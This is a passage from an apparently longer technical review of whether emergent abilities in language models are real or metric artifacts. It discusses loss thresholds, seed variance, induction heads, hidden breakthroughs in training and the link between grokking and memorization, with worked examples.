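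The log-likelihood of the correct option can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a small model gives each of the letters A, B, C and D a probability of 0.01, because it has not learned that the answer should be a letter. A larger model gives each letter 0.25. The loss on the correct letter falls from 4.6 to 1.4, but neither model can tell a right option from a wrong one. Du and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier study of BIG-Bench, in which the loss on correct options improved smoothly. The loss on incorrect options also fell, and the two separated only near the end of training.

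Du and colleagues found that scores stayed flat until the loss fell below 2.2 and then climbed gradually, which is a threshold rather than a jump. The threshold appears whichever axis is used, because scores that are flat against the loss are also flat against training time or computation. Smaller tests are worse at detecting small gains, however. Chance typically shifts a guesser's accuracy by about 0.4 points on MMLU's 14,042 questions and by 1.2 points on C-Eval's 1,346, so gains smaller than these could have gone unnoticed.

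A threshold in the loss also implies one in model size. With a fixed amount of training data, the loss of a model with *N* parameters roughly follows

*L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀ / *N*)^*α*,

where *L*∞ is the lowest loss that any size can reach and *N*₀ and *α* are constants. The loss reaches a threshold *η* at

*N* = *N*₀ (*η* − *L*∞)^(−1/*α*).

If *L*∞ is 1.7, *α* is 0.1 and *η* is 2.2, the critical size is 1,024 times *N*₀. Raising *η* to 2.25 reduces the critical size to about 395 times *N*₀. A small error in the loss threshold therefore causes a large error in the predicted size.

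The evidence comes from one team's models and could not be confirmed on other models. The largest model in Pythia, a public series with checkpoints saved during training, never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers did not release intermediate checkpoints. Du and colleagues did not rescore GSM8K, where the critique is most plausible because a correct answer usually takes several correct steps.

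### Easy and hard questions moving in opposite directions

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, scored 56 models on MMLU using −(1 − *p*)², where *p* is the correct option's share of the probability on all the listed options. This score ignores how a model divides its probability among the wrong options. Guessing uniformly among four options gives −0.5625.

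Three of their tasks showed clear emergence in accuracy. Under the continuous score, a Persian question-answering task improved smoothly, but MMLU and a multiple-choice arithmetic task from BIG-Bench still rose sharply, so the metric explains one of the three jumps. The arithmetic result does not contradict the smooth curves for GPT-3 on arithmetic, because the models, questions and score were all different.

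Wu and Lo then sorted the MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. As training computation increased, scores on the hardest questions worsened and then improved, while scores on the easiest improved, worsened and then improved again. Before the threshold these changes roughly cancelled out, and the overall score began to climb at about the point where scores on the easy questions began to improve again.

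Such cancellation can make a plateau look very flat. Suppose the average share *p* goes from 0.25 to 0.35 on every easy question and from 0.25 to 0.15 on every hard one. With equal numbers of each, the overall score moves only from −0.5625 to −0.5725. The models have changed considerably on both kinds of question, but they have not made the steady progress expected under the critique.

One of the hard questions suggests why a larger model might do worse. It begins "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from", and the correct ending is "cold to hot without external energy". Smaller models gave this ending an average probability of 0.18, and 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be a natural choice if "doesn't" were missing. A model that gets better at completing the familiar statement gets worse at this question until it learns to take the negation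 into account.

The sorting may have produced part of the pattern. Wu and Lo measured difficulty by the scores of the models below the threshold, then plotted those same models' scores. If those models all tend to choose option A, questions whose answer is A end up in the easy group. When larger models no longer favor A, scores fall on the easy group and rise on the hard group, even though no model has learned or forgotten an answer. Balancing the position of the correct option within each group would test this.

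Wu and Lo also forecast the rise by extending the easy and hard curves separately, and did better than a standard S-shaped fit. But they picked the threshold by eye from the full results, which a forecaster would not have had.

### What one model per size conceals

An emergence plot usually shows one model at each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* instead trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The models were trained on sums of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit sums. At many sizes they split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed, and the share that succeeded grew gradually with size.

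The table shows what such a split does to a plot, assuming that successful networks score 90% and failed ones 0%.

| Share of networks that succeed | Mean accuracy | Most common accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% |

A developer who trains one model per size will probably see a jump from 0% to 90% somewhere in this range, at a size that depends on chance. The mean rises smoothly, but few or no networks score near it. The networks still split into two groups under a continuous score, the largest loss on any token of the answer, so exact-match scoring does not create the split.

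The possibility of success did appear suddenly in these experiments. Networks first succeeded when depth reached three layers or width reached two attention heads per layer (attention heads are the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens), but most networks succeeded only at larger sizes. An emergence plot with one network per size could therefore put the minimum size for the ability far too high.

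Training large language models from scratch 80 times would be too expensive, so the researchers took Qwen2.5, a pretrained 0.5-billion-parameter model, and randomized its last attention layer and output layer. They then continued its training on news mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 different seeds. With 5% MMLU questions, most models scored near 0% on MMLU. With 10%, their scores formed two groups, and with more than 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher. At 10%, the negative log-likelihood also fell into two groups, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group. The loss on the training text did not split.

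Guessing would score 25%, so the models in the low group, which scored near 0%, were failing to produce a valid option. The split therefore mainly separates models that had learned the answer format from models that had not. The threshold in Du and colleagues' models may also reflect learning the format. However, they note that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved steadily from the start, and they attribute the difference to the difficulty of the questions.

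### Sudden drops during a single training run

Following one model through training avoids comparing separately trained models. Barez and colleagues describe the best-known example, from a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues. After the sequence A B C A B, a model with working induction heads predicts C, because it attends to what followed the earlier A B. Olsson and colleagues measured this use of context as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. The difference becomes more negative as the model benefits more from the additional context.

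This score changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads formed. The total loss showed only a small bump. The score is a difference between two cross-entropy losses, so a right-or-wrong threshold can't have produced the change. The change was sudden compared with a long training run, but it took about as many tokens as all the training before it.

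Olsson and colleagues also tested whether the heads cause the improvement. They built part of the induction mechanism into the architecture, so that a single layer could complete it. One-layer models then developed an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never acquire, and the transition came earlier in deeper models. This experiment is better evidence of a change in mechanism than the shape of a loss curve.

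In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar changes in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds per size. One prompt counts from 1 to 9, starts again and stops at 8, so the next token should be 9. The probability of 9 stayed very small for much of training and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints, which were mostly 1,000 steps apart. The timing varied randomly between seeds. Larger models learned the pattern earlier on average, and all the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned it by the end of training.

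They then took the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the copy after the jump and inserted them into the copy before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy had lacked little besides the ability to attend to the right tokens.

The sharp rise in probability is weaker evidence of a transition than it looks, even though probability is a continuous score. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is invisible on a linear probability axis, but it halves the loss from 9.2 to 4.6. Determining whether the model was improving during the plateau requires a plot of the log-likelihood.

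Baherwani and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting the loss itself on an artificial task. A one-layer transformer received 16 random bits and had to output 16 more, each indicating whether three particular input bits contained an odd number of ones. The loss on each output bit stayed level and then dropped, at a different time for each bit. In one example, the drop occurred between steps 2,500 and 3,000, so it took at most a fifth as long as the training before it. Two attention heads switched from attending to all the inputs about equally to attending to the three relevant ones.

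As in the sparse parity experiments, two of the three relevant bits give no information about the answer, so partial progress doesn't improve the network's predictions. When Baherwani and colleagues steered the attention heads towards the correct inputs, the network learned smoothly and almost at once, so the jump came from the difficulty of finding those inputs. The network had not fitted its training data before the drops came, so there was no delay of the kind seen in grokking.

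A claimed transition in a much smaller language model looks more like a metric artifact. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They found a transition in statistics such as average word length and the number of correctly spelled words, but did not see it in the training or validation loss. They regard these statistics as continuous measures that answer the critique. But a word is correct only if all its letters are right, so counting correct words has the same effect as exact match, and steady improvement on single letters could make the count rise suddenly.

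### Smooth totals made of sudden changes

A language model with a smooth loss curve may still have learned some skills abruptly, because the loss is an average over many skills. In Michaud and colleagues' quantization model, as Barez and colleagues summarize it, a language model learns separate units of ability, each possibly all at once. These units lower the total loss by different amounts because some are useful for much of the text and others only rarely.

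A simple calculation shows how such steps can add up to a smooth power law. Suppose the model learns skills in order of how often the text needs them, and learning skill number *k* lowers the total loss by 1/*k*². After *n* skills, the loss that remains to be removed is

1/(*n* + 1)² + 1/(*n* + 2)² + … ≈ 1/*n*.

This is about 0.1 after 10 skills, 0.01 after 100 and 0.001 after 1,000. The hundredth skill removes only about 1% of the remaining loss, too little to notice on the total loss curve. But on examples that depend on that skill alone, the loss would fall abruptly.

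Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such drops with a method called POLCA, which follows the loss on single examples and also divides up the changes in the model's weights. For one example, the change in loss between two saved copies is approximately

Δ*L* ≈ Σ (*g* · *b*)(Δ*θ* · *b*).

Here *g* is the gradient of the loss on that example, Δ*θ* is the change in the weights, and the sum runs over a chosen set of perpendicular directions *b*. Each term estimates how much of the change in loss came from movement in one direction. The full method adds a correction for curvature. Adding up a direction's terms over training gives a curve for each example, and a clustering algorithm groups examples with similar curves.

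They first trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, but sums with a carry made up at most about 51% of any cluster. With POLCA, such sums made up 97% of one cluster. About 36% of the POLCA clusters had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, but none of the clusters based on ordinary loss did. In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, POLCA found groups such as words that follow a sentence's opening clause. The ordinary losses of individual examples again showed sudden drops only very early.

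Most of the abrupt changes POLCA finds are in estimated contributions to the loss, while the loss on the same examples stays smooth. Suppose the loss on one example falls by 0.001 at every step, because of movement in one direction until step 2,000 and in another direction after that. Both contributions change abruptly at step 2,000, but the loss keeps falling at the same rate. Like the progress measures used to study grokking, POLCA can show when the source of an improvement changed, which may reveal a new mechanism, but it does not show that performance jumped.

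The 36% figure is also weak evidence of sharpness. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, which even a gentle curve has, and count the breakthrough as hidden if this point comes late on average.

Barez and colleagues cite this work, along with work by Du and colleagues and by Wu and Lo, as evidence that sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics, per-example losses and internal representations. The MMLU results support the claim about continuous metrics. POLCA only weakly supports the claim about per-example losses, because its late drops don't appear in the ordinary per-example losses. The artificial task of Baherwani and colleagues is a better example.

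The combined effect of several components can also change more sharply than any of them does individually. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, but their combined effect was a sharp transition. Researchers therefore cannot infer from a sudden change in the loss that any single component changed suddenly.

### Memorization that delays emergence

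Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, tried to produce emergence over model size with a task known for grokking. They start from the theory that a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit compete inside the network. Memorizing more examples requires larger weights, whereas the weights needed for a general rule don't grow with the number of examples. Above some critical amount of data, the rule needs smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay favours it.

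Huang and colleagues found that larger networks can memorize more examples and need less data to generalize. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, and the outcome depended on the network's width and the number of training pairs.

| Width | Training pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3,000 | Memorizes some pairs, then improves on training and test pairs together |
| 32 | 2,600 | Memorizes all pairs and does not generalize |
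| 32 | 3,000 | Memorizes all pairs, then generalizes partly |
| 64 | 3,000 | Memorizes all pairs, then generalizes almost perfectly |

Only the last row shows full grokking. In the first row, the network is too small to store its training set, so learning the rule also lowers its training loss. Its weights grow as it generalizes, whereas the weights of the grokking networks shrink.

They then mixed 3,000 addition pairs with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction pairs that had random answers, which the network could only memorize. Small networks that could learn addition by itself stayed near zero on unseen sums when trained on this mix. Networks generalized only when they were about 1,570 times larger than addition alone required, and the number of random pairs made little difference.

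Huang and colleagues explain that a small network needs its memorizing circuits for the subtraction pairs and uses them for addition too. A much larger network has enough spare capacity to also learn the general rule. When they gave the two tasks separate parameters, generalization emerged in smaller networks, as this explanation predicts. They suggest that pre-training creates similar competition, because a language model has to store a vast number of facts while learning general skills.

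This is a promising link between grokking and emergence, but the mixed experiment does not rule out a metric artifact because Huang and colleagues report only accuracy. Test loss falls late in training when a single network groks, but it could still fall gradually as network size increases, as it did when Mallinar and colleagues varied the amount of training data.

The reported results are also the best of three runs at each size. If 10%, 30% and 50% of runs succeed at three successive sizes, the best of three succeeds 27%, 66% and 88% of the time. Choosing the best run moves the apparent threshold to smaller networks and can make the rise look steeper than averaging the runs would.

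### Looking for grokking in pre-training

Grokking is hard to define for pre-training because a model sees most of its text only once. In Du and colleagues' corpus, 93.4% of the documents were never repeated. The loss on a document the model has not seen before is in effect a test loss, even if it is recorded as training loss. Without repetition, the training and test loss curves are therefore nearly the same, and there is hardly any room for one to lag behind the other.

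Du and colleagues still see a possible connection to grokking, because a language model may have fitted certain patterns, such as sums, while it is far from fitting the whole corpus, and could start to generalize on those patterns later. Their results do not test this, because they show scores staying at chance and then rising but do not include a separate training loss for the text that teaches the skills being scored.

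Barez and colleagues write that researchers have seen grokking almost exclusively in closed domains such as modular arithmetic, although general-purpose language models have shown "conceptually similar behaviour". They warn that pre-training differs from the usual grokking experiments in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data. They judge that current studies have not shown that the quantitative results carry over.

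In some of the similar cases they describe, the delay is between an internal change and a later improvement in behaviour, rather than between fitting the training examples and generalizing. During a sharp drop in the loss, models trained to fill in missing words developed attention patterns that follow a sentence's grammar, and their accuracy on a grammar test rose only afterwards. Suppressing these patterns delayed the grammatical ability. In another study, models formed circuits for recalling facts while their factual knowledge was on a plateau, and that knowledge then improved rapidly.

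A researcher could test for grokking by choosing repeated documents that a model has clearly fitted, finding unseen text that depends on the same rule, and tracking the cross-entropy on both. Under this metric, grokking would mean that the loss on the unseen text stays flat or rises after the model has fitted the repeated documents, and falls only later. A late rise in benchmark accuracy would not be enough evidence, because the model might only have learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter.
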